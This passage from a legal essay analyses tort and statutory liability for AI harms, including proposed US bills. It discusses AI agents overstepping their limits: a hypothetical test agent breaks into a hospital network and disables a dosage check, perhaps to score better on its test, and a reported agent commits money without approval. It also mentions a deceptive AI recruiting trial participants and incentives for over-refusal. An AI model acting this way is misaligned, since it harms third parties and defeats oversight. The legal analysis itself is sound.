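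Consumer groups mostly welcomed the Directive but wanted it to go further. BEUC, their European federation, had asked lawmakers to put the burden of proof on companies and to abolish the development-risk defence. The burden of proof matters more for AI, because a claimant has to make a plausible case before seeing any of the company's evidence, and someone harmed over months of private conversation may have little to show except the conversation. Reversing the burden entirely would go too far, since a developer would have to disprove a defect whenever a user blamed an illness on a chatbot.

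## Other legal analogies: negligence, professionals, agents and dangerous activities

Product liability does not cover every injury, but injured people can sue under other legal theories that don't require a product. These theories compare a developer to an ordinary careless company, a doctor, an employer, or someone who keeps a tiger.

The dosage example involves an app that somebody sold, so we need another example to show how these theories differ when nobody has sold anything. Suppose a developer is testing an AI agent on its own computers, as OpenAI was before the Hugging Face break-in. The agent gets into a hospital's network and switches off the check that blocks daily orders for methotrexate. A doctor later orders the drug daily by mistake, and a patient nearly dies. We will call this the hospital example.

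### Negligence and the company's conduct

A claimant in negligence has to prove that the defendant owed a duty of care, broke it, and so caused a kind of harm that the duty covers. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a runaway barge, Judge Learned Hand expressed the question of breach as an inequality. A defendant is careless if

*B < P × L,*

where B is the burden of a precaution, P the probability of an accident without it, and L the size of the loss. This is nearly the same comparison as the risk-utility test, so the app maker was also careless to do without the table that blocks daily methotrexate schedules.

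Negligence lets a court examine more of a developer's conduct than product liability does. Ramakrishnan, who defends negligence as the main basis of liability for general-purpose models, describes a developer whose software flags suspicious use for employees to review. If the developer has too few reviewers, it may have been careless even if the model's design is sound. Negligence also covers a developer that fails to protect its weights from thieves, hands a dangerous model to an obviously incompetent customer, or uses the model only internally. A jury can consider the training, tests, staffing and release decision together, without first deciding which of them belong to the product. This suits trained models well because so much of their safety depends on the company's practices surrounding the weights.

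Proving carelessness is expensive, so Ramakrishnan would let juries infer it from a clear malfunction. Negligence, like product liability, also rarely covers purely financial losses. In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), accountants carelessly approved a company's books, and a lender that relied on them lost money. New York's highest court would not let the lender recover for negligence. A developer whose poorly tested AI sales agent defrauds a customer could use the same rule as a defense.

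Ramakrishnan would close this gap by giving developers a duty to take care not to release agents whose actions would be crimes or intentional wrongs if a person did them. This duty has some precedent. In *Moore Charitable Foundation v. PJT Partners* (2023), New York's highest court let fraud victims sue an investment bank for failing to supervise an employee whom it should have known was likely to commit fraud. A developer is more directly connected to the wrong than the bank was, because it made the agent rather than merely hiring it. Ramakrishnan does not want a general duty to avoid causing distress, because developers might then owe damages for retiring a model that users had grown attached to.

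### Malpractice, and a chatbot accused of practising law

In an ordinary negligence case, a company can't defend itself just by showing that its competitors are equally careless. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), tugs lost their barges in a storm because they had no working radios to receive the forecast. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but the court held the owner liable anyway. Courts have traditionally treated doctors differently, by asking whether they followed the accepted practice of their profession.

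Bryan Choi considers applying this professional standard to AI developers in *AI Malpractice* (2024). The standard suits work that experts cannot reduce to uniform rules, because it tolerates a range of competent approaches. Training a model is partly work of this kind, since capable engineers disagree about data, rewards and tests. Choi favours strict liability for now, arguing that society does not yet depend on AI as it does on medicine. He would introduce the professional standard later, and only for the parts of the work where experts still disagree. His argument for strict liability weakens as more people rely on AI models.

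The professional standard could easily favour developers. AI engineers have no licensing board and few settled customs, and a handful of companies largely determine what is normal. If none of them tested long conversations, each could say it had followed accepted practice. Professionals also owe their duties mainly to clients, and the methotrexate patient was not a client of the engineers.

In *Nippon Life v. OpenAI*, filed in 2026, an insurer sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT itself had practised law without a licence. A woman who had settled a disability claim had used ChatGPT to try to reopen the case, and the insurer had to respond to her filings. Choi asks whether the engineers were competent, but the insurer's claim would succeed or fail regardless of how well they had trained the model, because licensing laws forbid unlicensed practice even when the advice is good.

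The methotrexate patient could similarly allege that the app did a pharmacist's job without a licence, but this might not help much. In *Brown v. Shyne* (1926), New York's highest court held that a chiropractor's lack of a medical licence was not evidence that he had treated a patient carelessly, though the state's legislature later changed the rule. The comparison is more useful for asking whether a competent pharmacist would have given the same answer, which is the test that scholars who treat the model as an employee would apply.

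### The model as an employee

An employer has to pay for wrongs that employees commit within the scope of their jobs, even if the employer chose and supervised them carefully. Scholars including Anat Lior and Mihailis Diamantis would apply this rule, called vicarious liability, to AI. It reflects how people give models tasks without choosing each step. It would also greatly simplify the patient's case. A pharmacist who told someone with arthritis to take methotrexate daily would plainly be careless, so the app maker would have to pay if its app gave the same advice, and nobody would have to explain how the model's weights produced it.

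Deciding what counts as carelessness by a model is difficult. Some scholars would compare its error rate with that of competent people. Suppose pharmacists give a wrong methotrexate schedule once in 1,000 answers. The app would be careless at four errors in 1,000 but not at one in 10,000, and a patient harmed by the better app would get nothing. A human pharmacist with the same record would still be liable for a careless mistake, so this method treats the app more leniently than a person. Ramakrishnan adds that the comparison becomes circular once most professionals use the same model, because they will then make the same errors it does.

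The employee analogy can also lead a court to examine the model's conduct when the developer's matters more. Ramakrishnan imagines a model that tells a user a poisonous mushroom is edible. If the model invented the answer, a court might call it careless. If it copied the answer from a bad database the developer supplied, the model arguably behaved reasonably, and the developer would escape vicarious liability even though the mistake was more clearly the developer's. The analogy fails more completely when a stranger has downloaded the weights, because the developer no longer gives the model any work.

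In *The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin propose judging AI by objective standards of behaviour, such as reasonable care, rather than by what a model intended or believed. The standards would apply to the people and companies that design, deploy and use the AI. This matters most where the law normally requires a guilty state of mind. A public figure suing a newspaper for defamation, for example, must show that the newspaper knew a statement was false or recklessly disregarded the truth. Ayres and Balkin would drop this requirement for a chatbot, because it has no liberty to protect, and ask instead whether the companies behind it had reasonably reduced the risk of false statements. The proposal makes less difference to the methotrexate patient, whose claims never depended on intent. It also leaves open whether the objective standard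 should be reasonable care or strict liability, under which even a careful company would have to pay.

*Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) proposes using a model's behaviour as evidence about the people behind it. The model's pursuit of goals would be a proxy for intent, its predictions for foresight, and its safety features for the standard of care. Courts would then map the links between developer, fine-tuner, deployer and user to divide the blame among them. The model would not become a legal person. Mukherjee and Chang point to Roman law, under which a slave had no legal personality but the master was liable for the slave's business dealings. He was liable in full if he had ordered them, and otherwise up to the value of the fund the slave managed.

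Safety features are good evidence of a company's care because people chose them, but a model's pursuit of a goal is much weaker evidence of human intent. In the hospital example, the agent's persistence may show that training had rewarded persistence, which is useful evidence of carelessness, but it does not show that anyone at the developer wanted a break-in.

### Finding the point where the agent went astray

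In *Acting with AI*, Yao (2026) uses the record of an interaction to divide responsibility between user and developer. One case, taken from a newspaper report, involves a man who asked an AI agent to arrange a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs.

Yao compares this agent to an independent contractor, whom a client tells what to achieve but not how. Clients are generally not liable for a contractor's methods. Since the agent has no money of its own, Yao would shift liability to a developer or deployer that set no spending limit and required no confirmation. If an agent abandons the user's goal altogether, Yao compares it to an employee on a "frolic", a departure from the job so large that the employer is no longer liable. Yao would then hold the developer strictly liable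 for a defective design, and the user would not be liable.

That last step depends on product liability, so a court would again have to decide whether the agent is a product. Product liability would not help the man in the Davos case anyway, because his loss was purely financial. (He ended up paying nearly 4,000 euros to attend.)

The methotrexate patient followed advice instead of delegating a task. Yao compares such users to professionals who rely on a consultant, and would ask whether the app showed its sources and uncertainty. If it displayed "once daily" as a plain fact, most of the fault would lie with the companies, but if it had marked the answer as unverified and told the patient to check it, more would lie with the patient. This approach is reasonable for a lawyer who files a brief full of invented cases, but harsh for a patient who has no training and an unhelpful label.

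Yao's practical proposals are more convincing than the analogies. Agents should ask for confirmation before risky or irreversible acts, show how certain they are, check periodically that they are still pursuing the user's goal, and keep records that nobody can alter without detection. If records are missing, courts could hold that against whoever controlled them. Yao concedes that users may start approving every request out of habit, and that nobody has tested the framework against real verdicts.

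### Tigers, dynamite and advanced AI

Gabriel Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* explains strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities using the examples of blasting with dynamite and keeping a pet tiger. If the tiger bites off a neighbour's hand, the owner has to pay, however strong the cage was. Under the Third Restatement, an activity qualifies if it creates a highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care, and is not in common use. The claimant doesn't have to prove a defect or carelessness.

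Weil, a law professor, and Renee Henson would both apply this rule to the most advanced AI. Henson's *I Am Become Death, the Destroyer of Worlds* (2024) stresses that developers admit they do not know what their technology can do. Weil's *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024) argues that nobody knows how to make arbitrarily capable systems safe. On this view, negligence is too weak a standard because it only requires companies to adopt established precautions, whereas a company that must pay for every injury has a reason to invent better ones.

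Ramakrishnan replies that releasing a model can itself be careless if the remaining risk is too high. In *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), Pennsylvania's Supreme Court held that a drug company can be negligent for selling a drug that is too harmful for anyone to use. Ramakrishnan's reply is a good answer where the danger is known, but it helps less with a risk that looked acceptable at release and turned out not to be, which is the case Weil cares about most.

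The rule also faces legal obstacles. Courts have generally refused to apply it to companies that sell dangerous things, such as guns, as opposed to people who use them. As more developers build models with dangerous abilities, it will also be harder to call the activity uncommon. Someone must also decide which abilities count. Ramakrishnan asks whether a model that finds weaknesses in complicated code belongs in the same category as one that can attack a power grid unaided. Henderson (2026), in *Rethinking Robot Liability*, objects to strict liability for all AI on similar grounds, since an AI treadmill and an AI demolition robot pose quite different risks. Weil's proposal is narrower and mostly avoids Henderson's objection.

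The more fundamental disagreement is about benefits that developers can't charge for. In one of Ramakrishnan's examples, a developer decides how freely its model should discuss safe and unsafe doses of a common medicine. If the developer must pay whenever someone uses the answer for self-harm, but earns nothing extra when an answer prevents an accidental overdose, it will make the model refuse too often. Weil would leave strict liability in place and subsidise useful AI. Ramakrishnan answers that a general subsidy does not change the incentive to refuse a particular question. We think Ramakrishnan is right about medicines, but that Weil has a stronger case for abilities such as designing new pathogens, where few users would lose much from a refusal.

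### When the developer could not pay

A defendant cannot fully pay an award that exceeds everything it owns. Weil argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that most of the expected harm from AI comes from disasters too large for anyone to compensate. Ramakrishnan gives an example of a developer with $5 billion in assets whose model could cause $200 billion of damage. The developer can choose among three safety programmes. The table adds the cost of each programme to the expected loss, first counting only what the developer could lose and then counting all the damage.

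| Safety programme | Cost | Chance of disaster | Developer's total under strict liability | Society's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $100 million | $4 billion |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $60 million | $2.01 billion |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $75 million | $1.05 billion |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $205 million | $400 million |

Under strict liability, a developer that cares only about money chooses the basic programme, although the comprehensive one is far better for everyone else. Ramakrishnan argues that negligence gives better incentives because a careful developer may owe nothing. On these figures, that is only partly true. If courts accept the advanced programme as reasonable care, the developer's total cost falls to $50 million and it chooses that programme. But if courts insist on the comprehensive programme, the developer must spend $200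 million to escape liability, so it does better to keep the basic one and risk bankruptcy.

One of Weil's two remedies is compulsory insurance that rises with a model's dangerous abilities, which Harvard Law School's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* (2026) lists among the main parts of the framework. An insurer covering the full $200 billion would have to charge about $2 billion with the basic programme and $200 million with the comprehensive one, so the developer would choose the comprehensive one. Weil accepts that the developer could not deploy the model if no insurer would offer such a policy and no investor would put up the money. Ramakrishnan and two co-authors had earlier suggested learning from the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which requires nuclear operators to insure themselves but caps their liability. Weil rejects a cap for AI because it would leave the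 public to bear the worst risks.

The other remedy is punitive damages for near misses. Weil imagines an AI system that runs a drug trial and deceives people into taking part. A hundred participants suffer $100,000 of harm each. The jury also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a disaster costing $1 trillion, an expected loss of $2 billion. Each of the hundred would receive a further $20 million in punitive damages, so that the developer pays for the risk of disaster as well as the harm it caused.

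With these figures, the developer bears the whole risk only if the near miss was certain to happen and come to light. If the chance of that was one in ten, a $2 billion award adds only $200 million to the expected cost of deploying the system. The award would have to be $20 billion to add the full $2 billion, and many developers could not pay that either.

Courts would also have to change their rules on punitive damages. They normally award them only for malice or recklessness, and Weil's award is 200 times the actual harm. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few awards of ten times the harm or more would be constitutional. In *TXO v. Alliance* (1993), it had upheld $10 million in punitive damages on $19,000 of actual loss, partly because the defendant's scheme could have done much more harm. But *TXO* concerned potential harm to the claimant, not to the whole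 world.

Nobody can estimate a 0.2% chance of disaster with much confidence. Weil replies that regulators would need the same estimate, and that a jury at least knows how one system failed. Another worry is that companies would fix small, embarrassing failures without reducing the large danger. In the comments on *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil concedes this and would reserve the heaviest awards for failures where preventing the small harm would also reduce the large risk. That is sensible, but it requires the jury to make another estimate.

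### Who pays under each theory

| Theory | Dosage example | Hospital example |
|---|---|---|
| Product liability | The companies pay if the app or model is a defective product | Probably does not apply, because nobody supplied the agent |
| Negligence | Each company pays if it was careless | The developer pays if it was careless in containing the agent |
| Malpractice | A company pays if it fell below accepted practice | The same, if the duty extends to strangers |
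| Agency | The app maker pays if a person giving that answer would have been careless | The developer pays if the break-in was within the agent's job |
| Abnormally dangerous activity | Does not apply | The developer pays even if careful, if the court accepts the analogy |

Malpractice mainly changes what must be proved. The defendants are the same companies, but their profession's customs determine whether they did enough. The proposals by Ayres and Balkin and by Mukherjee and Chang also concern proof. Negligence changes who pays, since it adds developers that sold nothing and excuses sellers that were careful. Under agency law or the rule for abnormally dangerous activities, even a careful company can have to pay. Yao's framework moves liability between the user and the developer.

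In the hospital example, the developer might argue that the agent was on a frolic. Whether it was depends on why it broke in. If it was looking for a way to score better on its test, it was still pursuing the task the developer had set, like an employee who breaks the law to meet a sales target. An agency claim would then succeed, and the injured patient would not have to show that the developer was careless in containing the agent.

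The methotrexate patient would do best to add a negligence claim to the product claims, as Garcia did, but the negligence claim will not always survive if the product claims fail. In *Lambert v. General Motors* (1998), which Ramakrishnan cites, a California appeals court held that a jury could not find a car's design sound and still find the company negligent for designing it that way. The patient's lawyer should therefore base the negligence claim on something other than the design, such as the developer's failure to act when a pharmacist reported the error in March.

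## Statutes proposed in the United States

Legislators have given American judges little guidance on whether AI models are products, but two proposals would write product liability for AI into statute. Durbin and Hawley introduced the *AI LEAD Act* in the U.S. Senate on 29 September 2025. The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, published in July 2026, is a model bill for state legislatures to copy. Other proposals would shield developers from some lawsuits or stop states from passing their own AI laws.

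The AI LEAD Act went to the Senate Judiciary Committee. PolicyRisk's tracking page, *AI LEAD Act*, still listed it only as introduced at the end of August 2026. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless both houses pass it first.

| Question | AI LEAD Act | Model bill |
|---|---|---|
| What is a product? | Nearly any software that helps to make decisions | A general-purpose model capable of serious harm |
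| Who is the maker? | Anyone who designs, codes, produces, owns or substantially modifies the system | The developer, unless somebody else altered the model unforeseeably |
| What is a defect? | Mostly the Third Restatement's tests, with a separate strict liability route | Whatever state law already treats as one, with extra factors to consider |
| Can the company blame the AI's autonomy? | The bill does not address this | No |
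| What helps with proof? | A court may infer a defect from the accident | A court may hold missing records against the developer |
| Can a contract remove the right to sue? | No | No |

### The AI LEAD Act

The U.S. Senate bill covers any software, tool or data system that uses "algorithmic or computational methods" to support predictions, recommendations or decisions. This includes the pharmacy app, the hand-written dose calculator and arguably a spreadsheet. The definition is oddly broad for a law about AI, but courts would not have to decide where ordinary software ends and AI begins. The argument that software is a service rather than a product would fail for everything the bill covers.

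The bill's definition of design includes the choice of training data, fine-tuning, and any "unexpected skills or behaviors" that appear in the product. So the companies in the dosage example could not argue that nobody designed the words "once daily". (Vermont General Assembly's *H.792* (2026) uses almost the same definition.) The patient would have more trouble calling the error a manufacturing defect, because, as Drug & Device Law (2025), a blog by lawyers who defend manufacturers, points out, the bill has no separate claim for manufacturing defects. The patient could still bring one under state law, which the bill overrides only where the two conflict.

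Under the bill, a claimant can win by proving careless design, a careless failure to warn, breach of an express warranty, or a defective condition that made the product unreasonably dangerous. The warranty claim covers any material, positive statement about the product, and the injured person need not have relied on it. A claimant might cite the description of ChatGPT as "built with safety in mind", although OpenAI would call that too vague to be a promise.

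The claim based on a dangerous condition copies the strict liability of section 402A. It may not help the patient who gets the one wrong answer in 10,000, because the bill is unclear about whether that patient must propose a reasonable alternative design. The bill requires one when a claimant alleges that a product is "unreasonably dangerous because of a defective design", which suggests strict liability, but the same sentence refers back to the paragraph on careless design. If courts follow the cross-reference, the patient can claim strict liability without proposing a better app, and the judge will probably ask what ordinary users expect. If courts follow the quoted words, the patient must propose a better app, and strict liability adds little to the negligence claim.

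The clause on inferring a defect from an accident contains the same cross-reference, so on a literal reading a claimant who relies on strict liability can't use the clause. The sponsors should fix both sentences.

The bill's list of recoverable losses would change the law more than any of its other provisions. It includes financial, reputational and mental harm, so the economic loss rule would no longer protect a developer whose model gives wrong tax advice. A million users who each lost fifty dollars could sue as a class. So could users of a faulty accounting program, since the bill covers nearly all software.

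The heading of the main section refers to liability for "harm to business or consumer", but the section that creates the right to sue mentions only attorneys general, individuals and classes of individuals. A firm whose records an AI agent deleted apparently could not sue under it. The same section lets claimants seek their lawyers' fees, which might make it worthwhile for the methotrexate patient to sue over one hospital bill.

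The bill mostly protects deployers. A court must dismiss a deployer from a case if the developer is also a party and can pay, unless the deployer substantially modified the product or deliberately misused it. A pharmacy that only used the app would usually be dismissed. The app maker probably would not, because it designed the app, which is a covered product.

When a developer and a deployer both contributed to the harm, each may be "jointly and severally liable for the portion of harm" it caused. This wording combines two incompatible rules. In the earlier example of a $500,000 loss and a bankrupt app maker, a judge who stressed "portion" would make the developer pay $150,000, and one who stressed "jointly" would make it pay $450,000.

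The bill would also apply to new suits over old injuries. Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* says this raises concerns about due process. The Supreme Court has allowed such laws before. In *Usery v. Turner Elkhorn Mining* (1976), it let Congress make coal companies pay for the lung disease of miners who had already left the industry.

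### The Future of Life Institute's model bill

The Future of Life Institute's bill makes a frontier model a product even when the developer delivers it as a service. It also treats harmful outputs as "the product of the model", even if nobody foresaw them. That phrase might mean only that the model produced the output, so the developer cannot blame chance. It might also mean that each output is itself a product. In that case, the patient could claim that the wrong answer was a manufacturing defect and would not have to propose a safer design.

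The narrower reading is more likely, because the bill's test elsewhere is whether the *model* is defective. A legislature that wanted the wider reading would have to be more explicit. It should also expect a First Amendment challenge, since a state can't remove constitutional protection from sentences by calling them products.

Under the bill, the developer is the manufacturer unless it proves that someone else caused the harm by substantially altering the model. Routine fine-tuning and prompt-writing never count as substantial alteration. The developer would therefore be the manufacturer in all three versions of the dosage example, including the one in which the app maker's instruction to simplify every prescription caused the error. But the patient would still have to show that the model was defective, and a model that gives the weekly schedule unless instructed otherwise may not be defective.

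If the model is defective, the developer, distributors and deployers are jointly and severally liable to the extent that each was a legal cause of the harm. The developer cannot use a contract to make the app maker reimburse it.

Both bills also forbid terms of use that take away a user's right to sue in court. Many companies' terms do this by sending disputes to private arbitration. Only the federal ban is likely to work fully, because the Federal Arbitration Act overrides state laws that single out arbitration terms, and only Congress can make exceptions to the Act. In *Marmet Health Care Center v. Brown* (2012), for example, the Supreme Court rejected West Virginia's rule against arbitration clauses in negligence cases about nursing homes.

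### Which models count as frontier models

The bill's summary and its text differ on its scope. Future of Life Institute's *Against AI Personhood and Towards AI as a Product* (2026) describes the covered models as those trained with a total of 10^26 computing operations. That description would exclude many of the best models. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with fewer operations.

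The text of the bill still covers them. It defines a frontier model by what the model can do and does not mention computation. The model must handle at least two kinds of mental work, such as language and reasoning, and be capable of causing death, serious injury, severe psychological harm or major disruption if nobody controlled it. The 10^26 figure appears only in the definition of a developer, as one of two ways to qualify. A company also qualifies if it "develops, maintains, or controls" a frontier model, which Anthropic does.

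The text, by contrast, is too broad, because nearly any chatbot can handle language and reasoning, and even a small one could cause severe psychological harm. According to the summary, start-ups and university researchers have nothing to fear, but the definitions exempt neither, and a start-up that fine-tunes a capable model arguably "develops" one. Making 10^26 a condition for every model, as in the summary, would exempt most of the 2026 Claude models along with the start-ups. A threshold based on the company's revenue would be safer, because better training methods do not lower revenue.

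### Whether the factors help the patient

The Future of Life Institute's bill leaves the meaning of "defective" to each state's existing law, so a state that requires claimants to prove a reasonable alternative design would still require it. The bill also requires courts to consider whether people could control the model, whether the developer had reasonable safety and security practices, and how well the developer tested the model before release.

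The testing factor helps the patient most. It includes specific tests for any high-risk field where people will foreseeably use the model, which surely includes medicine. A developer that never tested its model on drug schedules would have to explain why. It could not rely entirely on the fact that no competitor did so either, because under the bill, following the state of the art does not by itself rule out a defect. But a missing test is evidence of carelessness more than of danger, so the patient would still need to show that testing would have led to a safer model.

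The control factor could weaken the patient's case. A court would ask whether a person could have understood and overruled the model in time to prevent the harm, and the bill lists human approval of each output as one suitable safeguard. The developer could argue that the patient had this kind of control because they could have chosen not to take the tablets. The patient's best reply is that the court must also consider whether people had enough information to notice the risk.

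In states with the strictest product liability, the factors might make the patient's case harder overall. *Sullivan v. Werner* (2023) concerned a man who fell through a scaffold platform. The Pennsylvania Supreme Court upheld a decision to keep the jury from hearing that the scaffold met industry standards, because strict liability concerns the product and not the maker's conduct. Under the model bill, a developer could show a Pennsylvania jury its risk assessments, test reports and incident procedures, so a careful company with a dangerous model would be better off than it is now.

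The rule on records is a clearer gain. Developers would have to keep test results, logs and incident reports for six years, and a court could hold missing records against them without proof that they destroyed anything on purpose. A developer could try to avoid this by moving the case to federal court, where the stricter federal rule on lost electronic records might apply. The proposed rule also does not cover tests that a developer was never expected to run, so if nobody thought to ask about methotrexate, there may be no missing record.

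Under the bill, the patient would not have to argue over whether the model is a product, but would still face the expensive part of the case. The group has drafted a separate bill for the largest disasters, described in Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026). That bill compares frontier AI to abnormally dangerous activities and would make developers strictly liable.

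### Bills about AI agents

Neither product bill deals well with an agent that does damage while its developer is testing it. The AI LEAD Act's strict liability claim concerns a product's condition "at the time of sale or distribution", and nobody had sold or distributed the agent in the hospital example. A claim for careless design has a better chance, because the bill's definition of a developer includes a company that builds a system for its own use.

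The break-ins of 2026 led to more specific proposals. At a Senate hearing on 30 September, Hawley said of AI agents, "At the end of the day, they're a product" (Roll Call, *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents*, 2026). He and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, then introduced a bill on civil and criminal liability for hacking by agents (Graham, *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*, 2026). Hawley had announced that the bill would make companies liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment. Recklessness normally means ignoring a serious risk that one knows about, which is harder to prove than negligence. Liability for recklessness is also much narrower than what Hawley promised that same month, which was to make companies liable for whatever their bots do.

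A week later, Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, reports that the bill would make it easier for third parties to sue developers over harm caused by the developers' agents. Third parties have the strongest case for such help because they never chose to use the agent or agreed to any terms.

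### Protection in return for disclosure or certification

Some legislators would reduce developers' liability in exchange for disclosure. Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, introduced the Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act in June 2025. It would protect a developer from civil suits over a model's errors when a licensed professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, uses the model to serve a client. To qualify, the developer would have to publish its behaviour specification and an account of how it trained and tested the model, and tell professionals about known failures. The bill would not protect developers who act recklessly.

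The RISE Act would not affect the methotrexate patient, who asked the app directly. But if a pharmacist had asked the model and passed on the answer, the Act would let the patient sue only the pharmacist. This is partly reasonable, because pharmacists can check answers and carry insurance. American law already lets drug companies warn doctors instead of patients about most prescription drugs. But that rule applies only to warnings, and a patient can still sue over a badly designed drug.

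California's SB 813, which state senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025, would have state-approved private bodies certify AI models. The original bill gave certified developers a defence against claims for personal injury and property damage. The scheme's value depends on the certifiers, which developers would choose and pay. A federal proposal in the House, the FRONTIER Act, also relies on private verifiers. According to PolicyRisk's *HR9925*, the bill would give verifiers broad immunity, except for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct. Because this immunity would cover carelessness, verifiers would have less reason to refuse certification to a paying developer.

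The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), bill SB 3444, would require less of developers. A developer that had published a safety protocol and a transparency report would be liable for "critical harms" only if it caused them intentionally or recklessly. Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026) lists these harms as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, property damage of at least $1 billion, and the use of AI to develop weapons, such as biological weapons.

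Under that definition, a developer whose careless update poisoned 99 patients could owe all of them compensation, but might owe nothing if it poisoned 100. A developer would also qualify by agreeing to follow the European Union's safety and security requirements. It could then be immune in Illinois, even though complying with those requirements is no defence in Europe under the Directive.

When Congress has shielded an industry from lawsuits, it has sometimes given injured people another way to get compensation. Since the National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act of 1986, families have been largely unable to sue over a vaccine's design, but they can claim from a fund financed by a tax on vaccines. The RISE Act and the Illinois bill have no such fund, so injured people would bear the losses that developers no longer have to pay.

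### Federal preemption

Congress can also preempt, or override, state law, which matters a great deal here because product liability is mostly state law. Supporters of preemption argue that developers sell the same model everywhere and cannot sensibly follow fifty sets of rules. Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* counts about 100 AI measures that 38 states enacted in 2025. According to American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*, supporters of that draft say consistent national standards would help innovation.

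Congresswoman Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, released the Great American AI Act as a discussion draft in June 2026. The draft would require large developers to publish and follow safety plans, report incidents and submit to outside audits, according to *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) from Trahan's office. Hujber, writing for SSTI, an organisation that follows innovation policy, says the draft would override state laws on *developing* models but preserve common law remedies, laws of general application and laws on how people use AI.

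The methotrexate patient could therefore still sue under judge-made product liability law. Developers could more easily argue that Congress had overridden the Future of Life Institute's model bill, because it is a statute, it applies only to AI, and much of it concerns how they train and test their models. They could argue this even in a state where judges had reached the same result without a statute.

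Small differences in wording can decide such cases. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that a ban on additional state "requirements" for medical devices also blocked injured patients' lawsuits, because a judgment for the patient imposes a requirement. Even a clause that preserves lawsuits does not protect every claim. The statute in *Geier v. American Honda* (2000) had such a clause, but the Court still rejected a claim over a missing airbag because it conflicted with federal safety policy.

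Senators were negotiating a different bargain in September 2026. *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* (Rozen, 2026) describes a duty to design AI products with the goal of preventing "catastrophic risks" and a government power to block some releases. The draft would also override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). If it also overrode ordinary injury claims, the methotrexate patient would lose a remedy, and the new design duty would not cover a single overdose.

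The Trump America AI Act, drafted by the Tennessee Republican Marsha Blackburn, combines a duty of care with narrower preemption. It would let states give people greater protection (Barnes & Thornburg (2026), in *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability*). Another draft, by the policy analyst Dean Ball, would pause new state AI rules for three years while reinforcing the common law as a way to hold companies accountable (Ball (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025*). One can therefore support both preemption and lawsuits, although politicians often treat the two as opposites.

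### Innovation, insurance, open weights and deterrence

Opponents of wider liability argue that it would slow American companies down while China catches up. Roll Call reports that the Republican senators Rick Scott and Joni Ernst stressed competition with China at the September hearing. Supporters reply that other industries have coped with such liability. The Transparency Coalition, quoted by the Senate Judiciary Committee, notes that product liability and consumer protection laws cover everything "from car brakes to aspirin".

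Research on older industries gives each side some support. The economists Kip Viscusi and Michael Moore found in 1993 that manufacturers with higher liability costs generally spent more on research, except where those costs were very high. But Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo found that patents for medical implants fell by about a third, relative to other medical devices, after lawsuits drove suppliers such as DuPont out of that market in the early 1990s. Congress responded in 1998 by protecting suppliers whose materials met the buyer's specifications.

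The implant case suggests that the main danger is to customers who bring a supplier little revenue and a lot of risk. A developer facing the model bill might stop serving small medical companies but keep selling chatbots to everyone else. That is a reason to exempt the developer from liability when an app maker's instructions caused the error, but not a good reason to protect a developer whose own model gets drug schedules wrong.

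Supporters of liability also hope that insurers will demand safer models in exchange for lower premiums, but insurers have been cautious so far. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy forms for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for harm from generative AI. One faulty update can injure the customers of a thousand apps in a single day, so an insurer can't count on only a few claims each year, as it can with kettles. Joint liability adds to the risk for a small app maker, which could owe a whole award because of a flaw in somebody else's model. Neither product bill requires anyone to carry insurance.

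Both bills would be hard on developers that publish their models' weights. Under the AI LEAD Act, a change that the developer reasonably anticipated is not a substantial modification, and every developer now anticipates that someone will remove the safeguards. The model bill reaches the same result explicitly. Supporters can argue that a developer should not escape responsibility by releasing a model it knows people will make dangerous. Opponents can reply that no developer can supervise strangers' computers, and that the bills would leave only a few large companies with closed models. The European exemption for non-commercial open-source software is a reasonable compromise, because a company that builds a free model into a paid app is still liable for it.

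The disagreement about deterrence partly concerns whether lawsuits can replace regulation. The Future of Life Institute promotes its product bill as a way to encourage safety without additional regulation. Ramakrishnan thinks liability alone is inadequate and in some respects "perverse", because society depends on developers to discover the risks of their own models. He wants the government or neutral experts to check their work beforehand. The model bill partly addresses his concern by treating poor testing as a sign of a defect.

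### The American Law Institute and the new Congress

The American Law Institute could influence judges without legislation, as it did with section 402A. Geistfeld's project there on civil liability for AI began in 2024. It will produce a set of Principles, which recommend rules, because there are still too few AI cases for a Restatement to summarise. The project is at the drafting stage, and a draft becomes the Institute's official position only when its council and members approve it. Judging by the drafters' articles, the project is unlikely to recommend strict liability for every harmful answer.

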